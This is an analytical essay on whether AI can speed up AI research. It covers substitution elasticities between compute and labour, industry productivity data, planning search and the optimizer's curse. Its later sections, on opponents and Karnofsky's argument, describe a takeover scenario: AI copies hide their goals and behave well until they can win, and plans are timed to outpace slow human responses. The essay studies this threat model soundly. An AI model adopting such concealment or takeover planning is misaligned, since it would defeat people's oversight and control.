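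| Elasticity | Researchers 100 times slower | Researchers 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plan is fixed) | Work takes 50 times as long | Work goes 2 times as fast |
| 1/2 | 30 times as long | 3.3 times as fast |
| 1 | 10 times as long | 10 times as fast |
| 2 | 2 times as long | 50 times as fast |

The two effects are equal only when the elasticity is one, so someone can consistently believe that the slow company would be crippled and that the fast one would gain little. The thought experiment shows that thinking matters at today's speed, which nobody in the exchange denied.

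Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection using the example of wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less, but one with 100 times the usual water grows hardly any more. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this. Researchers in 2025 used more than ten million times as much computing as researchers in 2012, and both computing and labour kept mattering throughout. He adds that a species that thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same argument about human companies. Unless someone can show that extra thinking stops helping at around human speed, he sees no reason to expect a jump beyond human speed to bring a smaller gain than the jump from that species' speed to ours.

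Human speed may not be an arbitrary point, though, because AI companies have fitted their methods to it. One critic observed that SlowCorp would struggle partly because its methods were designed for a company with far more labour per chip. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, but it would have 50 years of thinking to find better ones. Another critic disputed the evidence from growing computing power. If researchers are limited by how many experiments they can run at close to the size of the largest models, that number has barely grown since 2012, because the models have grown too.

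### How far thinking replaces experiments

Whitfill and Wu tested both views using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If companies responded by buying far more computing for each employee, computing and labour substitute for each other easily.

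By this method the elasticity is about 2.6, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing came with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the company's largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking brings no progress without more experiments.

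A company that automates its researchers but can't get more chips could keep accelerating its progress if the elasticity is above one, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below one, progress could keep accelerating only under conditions in which human researchers alone would already set off an explosion of progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

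The data can't show which result is right. AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%, a ratio 27 times higher, though the two sources may not define research in the same way. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect either result if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed, both results would be distorted, especially the second, since a constant ratio means a constant number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this, and they and their co-authors on Cunningham's paper call the findings inconclusive.

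The two specifications differ in whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from smaller experiments as fixed. An AI that was better at this than people could run more experiments on the same chips, so it could make faster progress even if the elasticity were zero. The low estimate describes how people have done AI research, and it leaves out the change of plan that would matter most, which is switching to smaller experiments.

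Some evidence suggests that it would be hard to replace large AI experiments with small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that better methods had raised the efficiency of the largest training runs by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but that of small runs by only 1.5. Small experiments tend to undervalue methods whose benefits appear mainly at large scale.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before these estimates, considers the same obstacle. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought argues that better methods reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. It estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, so chips that can run 100 experiments today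 could run 200 equivalent ones six months from now. That gain disappears in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, because a company that uses better methods to train a more capable model then needs more demanding experiments to improve it. The workaround therefore helps most when a company uses the new methods to finish its runs sooner instead of making them more ambitious.

Even with enough experiments, research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Forethought gives an example in which the number of AI researchers doubles each time software becomes twice as efficient. If the first doubling in efficiency takes 2 months and each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the next two take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as much, the next two take 1.5 and 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs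 twice as much research as the last. The estimates Forethought cites for image recognition point to acceleration, but their range also includes a slowdown.

A more recent model raises Newman's concern again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks only people can do limit overall progress however fast the others go. Progress then depends on how quickly the human-only share shrinks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the longest tasks that AI completes half of the time. Tadepalli estimates from these measurements that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At that rate, the human-only share would fall from 4% to 0.4% in about two and a half doublings, or 11 months at the pace METR measured from 2023 to 2025.

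The 11-month figure depends on the strong assumption that a task's length is all that makes it hard for AI, but Newman's messy activities may be hard for other reasons. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. Even so, only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs, produce an acceleration that sustains itself with fixed chips and staff. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability.

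### The record so far

Most of the evidence about how much AI has sped up AI research comes from companies that sell AI or from people's impressions of their own work, and both deserve caution. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks with AI than without it, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures from inside the industry. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in the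 overall pace of progress. This is also a company's judgement of itself, but it runs against the company's interest in advertising its product.

Outside the AI companies, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%.

| What somebody measured | Gain | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic | about 8 times | Company's own count |
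| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | about 4 times | Staff's own estimates |
| Coding activity | up to 2.8 times | Economists' study |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates |
| Software releases | 1.3 times | Economists' study |
| Overall pace of progress, as judged by Anthropic | no sustained doubling | Company's own finding |

The gains tend to shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished result, as Amdahl's law would predict. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times faster, coding would have taken about 36% of the time needed for a release, and even instant coding could not raise releases by more than about 56%. But programmers with a fast assistant also write things they would not have bothered with before, some of which they never release. This unreleased work is extra work done in the same time, as in Gustafson's argument,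 and is not a sign that anything held up the releases.

Anthropic's two figures, a fourfold gain for its staff and no sustained doubling overall, are compatible. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a third of the work goes four times faster and the plan stays the same, the whole goes 1.33 times faster. If the plan can change, with an elasticity of substitution of one, the whole goes 1.6 times faster. Both results are below two, so the lack of a sustained doubling can't show whether the company has changed its plans.

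Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If the staff's fourfold gain arose over those 16 points, it comes to about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold increase. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average may understate the gain from the latest models.

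### Unavoidable steps or plans not yet changed

The small overall gains could mean that AI research contains steps that nobody can hurry, or that companies still follow plans made for human programmers. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, and organisations take time to reorganise their work around a new tool. Results from the first 18 months or so are therefore weak evidence about which slow steps are unavoidable.

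In code review, for example, many teams require a person to read every change before it goes into the product, so an assistant that writes code faster lengthens the queue. A team could change this policy and let machines check routine changes, but somebody would first have to spend time establishing that the machines' checks are reliable.

Chip designers face a stricter version of the problem. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) argues that generating a design faster doesn't let a responsible reviewer accept it any sooner. An AI can produce more variants than the engineers and test machines can examine, and the number of accepted changes may then fall. Wang proposes recording which checks depend on which parts of the design, so that a change triggers only the checks it could have affected. But some small edits alter signal timing across the whole chip, and Wang accepts that nearly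 every check may then have to run again. Replanning would therefore remove part of the wait, and how much would depend on the edit. Wang offers an argument and invented examples, but no measurements from real projects.

AI companies also seem to have begun changing their plans. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI was moving chips towards thinking, as a planner does when thinking becomes more useful relative to experiments. But the original share must have been below 1%, and OpenAI did not say how far below, so the new share could still be small.

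Anthropic has compared Claude with its own researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. The company reports that its 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The forecast in *AI 2027* relied on this skill, which Newman expected to come late. But the win rate doesn't show how much better the winning choices were. An AI could win 64% of such comparisons and avoid only a few per cent of the experiments, which is far less than would be needed to make the chips 100 times more useful.

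Newman asked for a full list of the activities in AI research, which would show where the slow ones are. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has since sorted its own work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. The company published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't tell which activities haven't sped up or whether anyone has looked for ways around them.

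An experiment inside an AI company could directly measure how well thinking can substitute for computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, with AI systems supplying the extra labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling only the researchers achieved nearly as much as doubling both, the shortage of experiments would be a weak limit. If it achieved almost nothing extra, computing would be limiting progress under the teams' current methods. Researchers who think much faster might still find other methods, so the trial would need repeating as the AI improved.

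## Finding a faster plan and carrying it out against opponents

AI companies have sped up parts of their research, but nobody yet knows how good their systems are at finding plans that people would have missed. The reply to Amdahl's law depends on this skill. A planner has to search possible plans, estimate how long each would take, and carry out the one it picks, sometimes while people try to stop it.

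### The search

Take a planner that can choose among ten actions at each step of a project. It has 100 possible plans of two steps, 1,000 of three steps and 10²⁰ of 20 steps. If it checked a billion plans every second, it would need about 3,000 years to get through the 20-step plans. Thinking faster helps surprisingly little, because each further step multiplies the number of plans by ten. If the planner becomes s times faster, the plans it can search in the same time get longer by only

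log s / log b

steps, where b is the number of actions to choose from. With ten actions, a planner that becomes 1,000 times faster gains three steps, and one that becomes a million times faster gains six.

The writer Ramez Naam used similar reasoning to argue that AI won't suddenly leap ahead of people. He said many real problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, so each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the proofs behind such arguments mostly concern methods that always find the exact best answer, even in the hardest cases, and that people rarely need that much.

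One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. Most theorists expect that no method solves every large case quickly, but mathematicians have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 stops. By 2007 they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 towns that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. They know this without knowing the shortest route because they can calculate a length that no route can beat.

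Programs that search for plans can sometimes find both a good plan and a lower limit on the time any plan needs. Gwern quotes results from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose program worked on an airport task with 13,840 possible actions. It found a plan of 85 time steps and proved that no plan of 65 steps exists, so the quickest plan has between 66 and 85.

Gwern also recommends changing the problem, for example by painting lines on the floor for a warehouse robot that navigates badly. He concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent, and that anyone who wants to establish a limit on what an AI can do has to analyse the particular task.

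That is a good answer to the claim that search is hopeless in general, but it doesn't make search easy in a laboratory. A route-finding program knows every distance, so it can score a route exactly in a fraction of a second. The enzyme team has to guess how long a new plan would take and whether it would work. Approximation also saves thinking time but not waiting time, since a plan within 1% of the shortest still contains every unavoidable step. Changing the problem helps only if the new answer still serves the goal. For example, a regulator that asked for five-year survival data may not accept a three-month blood test.

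Knowing the subject can shorten a search far more than thinking faster can. If the planner knows that eight of the ten actions at each step are useless, the number of plans to search falls from 10²⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million. To get the same benefit from speed alone, it would have to think roughly 100 trillion times faster. Some of that knowledge comes from reasoning, but much of it comes from earlier tests.

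In a companion essay, *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that critics often dismiss a technology because one way of building it has a step that seems too hard, when only one of the possible ways has to work. Ten plans that each have a 10% chance of working give a 65% chance that at least one does, if they fail independently. But that is the chance of succeeding eventually, and a planner that tried ten 30-day plans one after another might need 300 days. The Apollo and Manhattan projects, which Gwern cites, could pay for several routes at once. He accepts that a single bottleneck can block a technology if a physical law stands in the way, or if every known way of doing one step is very difficult.

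### The optimizer's curse

A planner that has found thousands of plans still has to choose one using estimates that contain errors. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that always picking the option with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average. This happens even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

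A short proof in Yakov Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) also applies to plans and their lengths. Let Q be the plan that is truly quickest. The planner's chosen plan has an estimate no longer than Q's, or the planner would have chosen Q, and its true length is no shorter than Q's. It therefore overruns its estimate by at least as much as Q does. Since Q's average overrun is zero, the chosen plan's average overrun is at least zero.

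A plan chosen because it looks fastest can take much longer than estimated. Suppose 1,000 plans would each take 100 days, and the planner's estimates err independently with a standard deviation of 20 days, so about two thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates would be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations too low, so the planner would expect the fastest-looking plan to take about 35 days when it would take 100.

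| Plans compared | What the quickest-looking plan promises | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 3 | 83 days | 100 days |
| 10 | 69 days | 100 days |
| 100 | 50 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 35 days | 100 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 100 days |

So a faster search produces more plans that look better than they are. This differs from the planning fallacy, in which people's estimates are too optimistic to begin with. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, compares the search problem with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

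The curse is strongest when the plans are equally fast. If one plan is much quicker than the rest, the planner will usually pick it, and its estimate will be about right on average. (Smith and Winkler first overstated how quickly the disappointment fades as the options move apart, and published a correction in 2007.) The curse is also weaker when the errors are shared. If every plan relies on the same guess about how fast cells grow, a mistake in that guess shifts all the estimates together without making any one plan look best. If half of the variance of the errors were shared, the quickest-looking of the 1,000 plans would have an estimate of about 54 days instead of 35.

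### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and moving it towards what is typical for plans of that kind. If the true lengths of plans vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the estimates err with standard deviation σ, the best guess for a plan is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the estimates are perfect, σ is zero and the guess equals the estimate. If the plans all actually take the same time, τ is zero and every guess equals the average. The table applies the formula to 1,000 plans that take 100 days on average.

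| How much plans really differ (τ) | Typical error (σ) | What the quickest-looking plan promises | What it takes on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 20 days | 35 days | 100 days |
| 10 days | 20 days | 28 days | 86 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 8 days | 54 days |
| 20 days | 10 days | 28 days | 42 days |
| 20 days | none | 35 days | 35 days |

Searching for a faster plan helps when some plans really are faster than others. In the third row, the planner finishes in 54 days, nearly twice as fast as with an average plan, although the predicted time was eight days. Halving the error saves another 12 days and makes the predicted time longer.

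When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes the forecasts but not which plan looks fastest. It can change that too when some plans are less familiar than others. Suppose the enzyme team estimates 60 days for a familiar plan, with a typical error of 5, and 40 days for an untried plan, with a typical error of 40. If τ is 20 days and the average is 100, the corrected estimates are 62 days for the familiar plan and 88 for the untried one, so the team should follow the familiar plan. Replanning relies on untried plans, whose estimates need the largest correction.

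The team must supply the average and the spread, which Ben-Haim considers the weak point of the method. If the assumed average is wrong, some bias remains, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Earlier projects can provide the numbers for similar plans, but they may be a poor guide to a plan that needs a thousand years of thought. Ben-Haim instead proposes fixing a requirement and choosing the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. With a 90-day deadline, the familiar plan could overrun by six times its typical error and still finish in time, and the untried plan by only 1.25 times its own. The team would again choose the familiar plan, but it would still have to estimate the typical errors.

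### Trials bring the waiting back

More thinking can remove calculation errors from an estimate, but to remove errors that come from facts nobody has measured, the planner has to try the plan, or at least its doubtful steps.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be known when a hospital needed the prediction. A more careful thinker might have noticed this beforehand, but the developers had checked the tool and thought it worked. A planner that picks the best-looking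 of 1,000 plans can be misled in the same way.

Whether a trial is worth running depends on how long it takes and how often the team will use the plan. In the 1,000-plan example, trials that cut the typical error from 20 days to 10 would save 12 days on a single project, so they help only if they take less than 12 days. If the doubtful step is growing cells for 25 days, the team would do better to skip the trial and start the project. If the team has 100 enzymes to study, one trial could help with all of them.

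### How well present systems plan

Tests of today's language models mostly measure a simpler skill, which is scheduling a given list of steps, with known lengths and a required order, so that the whole job ends as early as possible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, built 600 such problems with 5 to 100 steps each. An answer counted as correct only if it respected every dependence and matched the length of the critical path.

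When the models wrote the schedule themselves, they got 96% of the five-step problems right but only 5% of the 100-step problems. When they only translated the problem into a list of constraints and left the scheduling to a standard program, they got 83% of the 100-step problems right. They did much worse when they translated the problems into PDDL2.1, a language designed for planning problems. They recorded only about a tenth of the dependences and solved about 5% of the problems on average, and none of those with 80 steps or more.

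Zhang and colleagues also tested models on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where stations and cooks are limited. With the scheduling program, the models solved 98.8% of the tasks. When a task changed partway through, for example because new work arrived, the score fell to 46.1% with the program and 23.9% for models planning on their own. Letting the model revise only the constraints that the change affected raised the score with the program to 84.5%. The test with changing tasks is the most relevant to real projects, where deliveries are late and experiments fail.

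An earlier kitchen test, *Robotouille* (2025), included actions that take time, such as boiling water, during which a good cook does something else. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks without such delays and 11% of those with them. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), simple agents running on newer models completed between 16% and 60% of the tasks with delays. A method that organises what the agent has seen and looks up similar earlier runs raised this to between 66% and 86%, though for one of the three models, looking up earlier runs did not improve the result.

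These studies score the models against a correct or best possible answer, so they don't show whether people would do better. People have been tested on a simpler puzzle, stacking blocks in a required order. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023 that 39 of 50 people found a valid plan, and a year later OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of a set of such puzzles. But the steps in that puzzle take no time, so it doesn't test whether a planner can avoid slow ones. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with Anthropic researchers is closer to choosing among real plans, but each choice covers only the next step.

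The scheduling scores probably understate what the best systems can do, because Zhang and colleagues used small or cheap models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The scores are also weak evidence about replanning, because each problem lists every step and its exact length. A planner that wants to avoid growing cells has to think of an unlisted step and guess how long it takes.

### When other people resist

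A rival company, a regulator or a government may try to delay a planner, whereas a physical process such as cell growth doesn't react to the plan. In ordinary research, the time floor limits how many times faster than people a planner can finish, but in a conflict, what matters is whether the plan ends before the other side notices it and responds. A floor of 30 days therefore protects people who can respond within 20 days, but not people who need a year.

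The quickest plan may not be the best one in a conflict. A company might need 40 neighbouring plots of land for a factory, and the landowners would refuse to sell if they knew the reason. It could buy one plot a week, with a 2% chance each week that somebody notices, or ten plots a week, with a 20% chance each week. The quick plan takes four weeks instead of 40, but it needs more money and staff at once and is easier to notice.

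| How soon the owners respond | Chance that the 40-week plan succeeds | Chance that the four-week plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 45% | 41% |
| After two weeks | 46% | 64% |

If the owners respond at once, the slower plan is slightly safer. If they take two weeks, the quick plan only has to go unnoticed for its first two weeks, which makes it the better choice. Faster planning therefore helps most against opponents who respond slowly.

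How quickly people respond depends partly on what they have prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading is thought to have played a part. As prices fell, an exchange's computers paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. About five weeks later, regulators approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. People needed weeks to write the rule, but it could then stop trading without waiting for anyone to decide, even for programs that trade in millionths of a second.

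The regulators had added a slow step to other people's plans, as banks do when they hold a large transfer for a day and companies do when they require two signatures. Such steps delay honest users too, so people prefer ones that apply rarely, like the trading pauses. They also help only if every route to the goal includes them, which is what makes a step a landmark, and their designers can't be sure they know every route.

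People can also respond faster in an emergency. In 2020, a review of vaccine data that normally took six months took three weeks. A planner that expects people to respond as slowly as they do in ordinary times may therefore be wrong.

Opponents also make the optimizer's curse worse. A planner that has picked the best-looking of 1,000 plans should distrust its estimate and test the plan first, but a test may alert the other side, and the planner may not get another attempt if the first fails. It also has to predict how people will respond, and they can change their behaviour once they see what it is doing. Chess programs face opponents, but they know all the rules and can rehearse millions of games in private. Gwern uses chess to show how small advantages build up. By the standard rating formula, the best program of 2016 would score about 94% against the strongest human player in a single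 game, and would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. That advantage grows with repetition, so it helps less in a contest that happens once.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could win a conflict with humanity without a brilliant plan. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside whether AI systems would want such a conflict and asks what would happen if they wanted one and worked together. He thinks there would be a serious problem even if each system were only about as capable as a skilled person. The usual argument instead involves a superintelligent AI that invents new technology or manipulates people.

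His reason is that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to pay for more copies.

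Karnofsky expects people to build and run huge numbers of AI systems because they are profitable, and to put them to work throughout the economy. In his scenario, systems that wanted control would mostly behave well while this happened and would act only when they could win. The minimum time that slow steps take would then give little protection, because people would carry out those steps themselves. The planner would have no deadline, so it would need patience more than fast thinking.

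Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs, but doubts that these would be enough. He writes that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people still go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to act together. He offers this as an analogy and does not measure how fast people or governments respond. The analogy also leaves out the risks of waiting. Companies replace their models often, so a system that waits may not be running when the chance comes. A plan that depends on many copies pretending for years also gives people many chances to catch one of them, and Karnofsky expects scattered incidents.

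The 300 million copies may also get less done together than one would expect from their number. In the experiments with teams of agents, adding members often brought smaller and smaller gains, and some teams did worse than a single agent. Karnofsky assumes that his systems coordinate, which is reasonable because his post asks only what would follow if they did.

### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress for reasons that have little to do with how clever AI becomes. They compare AI with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, factories gained little from electric power. The benefits came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and reorganised work and training to match. This replanning took decades because people had to rebuild the factories and learn by experiment how to run them.

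Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compare two AI projects. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but this has taken more than two decades because developers can safely expand road testing only a little in each round. Where new knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy, they think societies probably will not let AI developers scale up those experiments quickly, and should not.

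*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, argues that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. It also expresses doubt that fast computation gives a decisive advantage in many tasks. Fast computation does give one in chess, but Narayanan's slides on the same essay say that "most tasks aren't like chess". The guide argues that election forecasting is different because trained people with simple tools already get most of what the available data can offer, and the rest is chance.

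On conflict, they hold that it isn't especially hard for people to keep AI systems under control, even without first making sure that the systems share human values. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It also rejects the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

The argument about factories and cars is strongest for an AI that works with people's permission, because its plans depend on steps that people take. An AI that opposed people would not have a car company's reasons for avoiding unsafe experiments. It would still need data, materials and machines, which people could refuse to supply. Many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore choices people make, and they protect people only as long as people keep making those choices.

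Karnofsky expects people to give up those choices because handing work to AI is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns, regulation and habit to slow the handover wherever mistakes have serious consequences. A better estimate of the time floor would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what people will do. It would be more useful to know how much authority companies and governments give to AI systems each year, how long a misbehaving system runs before somebody notices, and how long it then takes to stop it.
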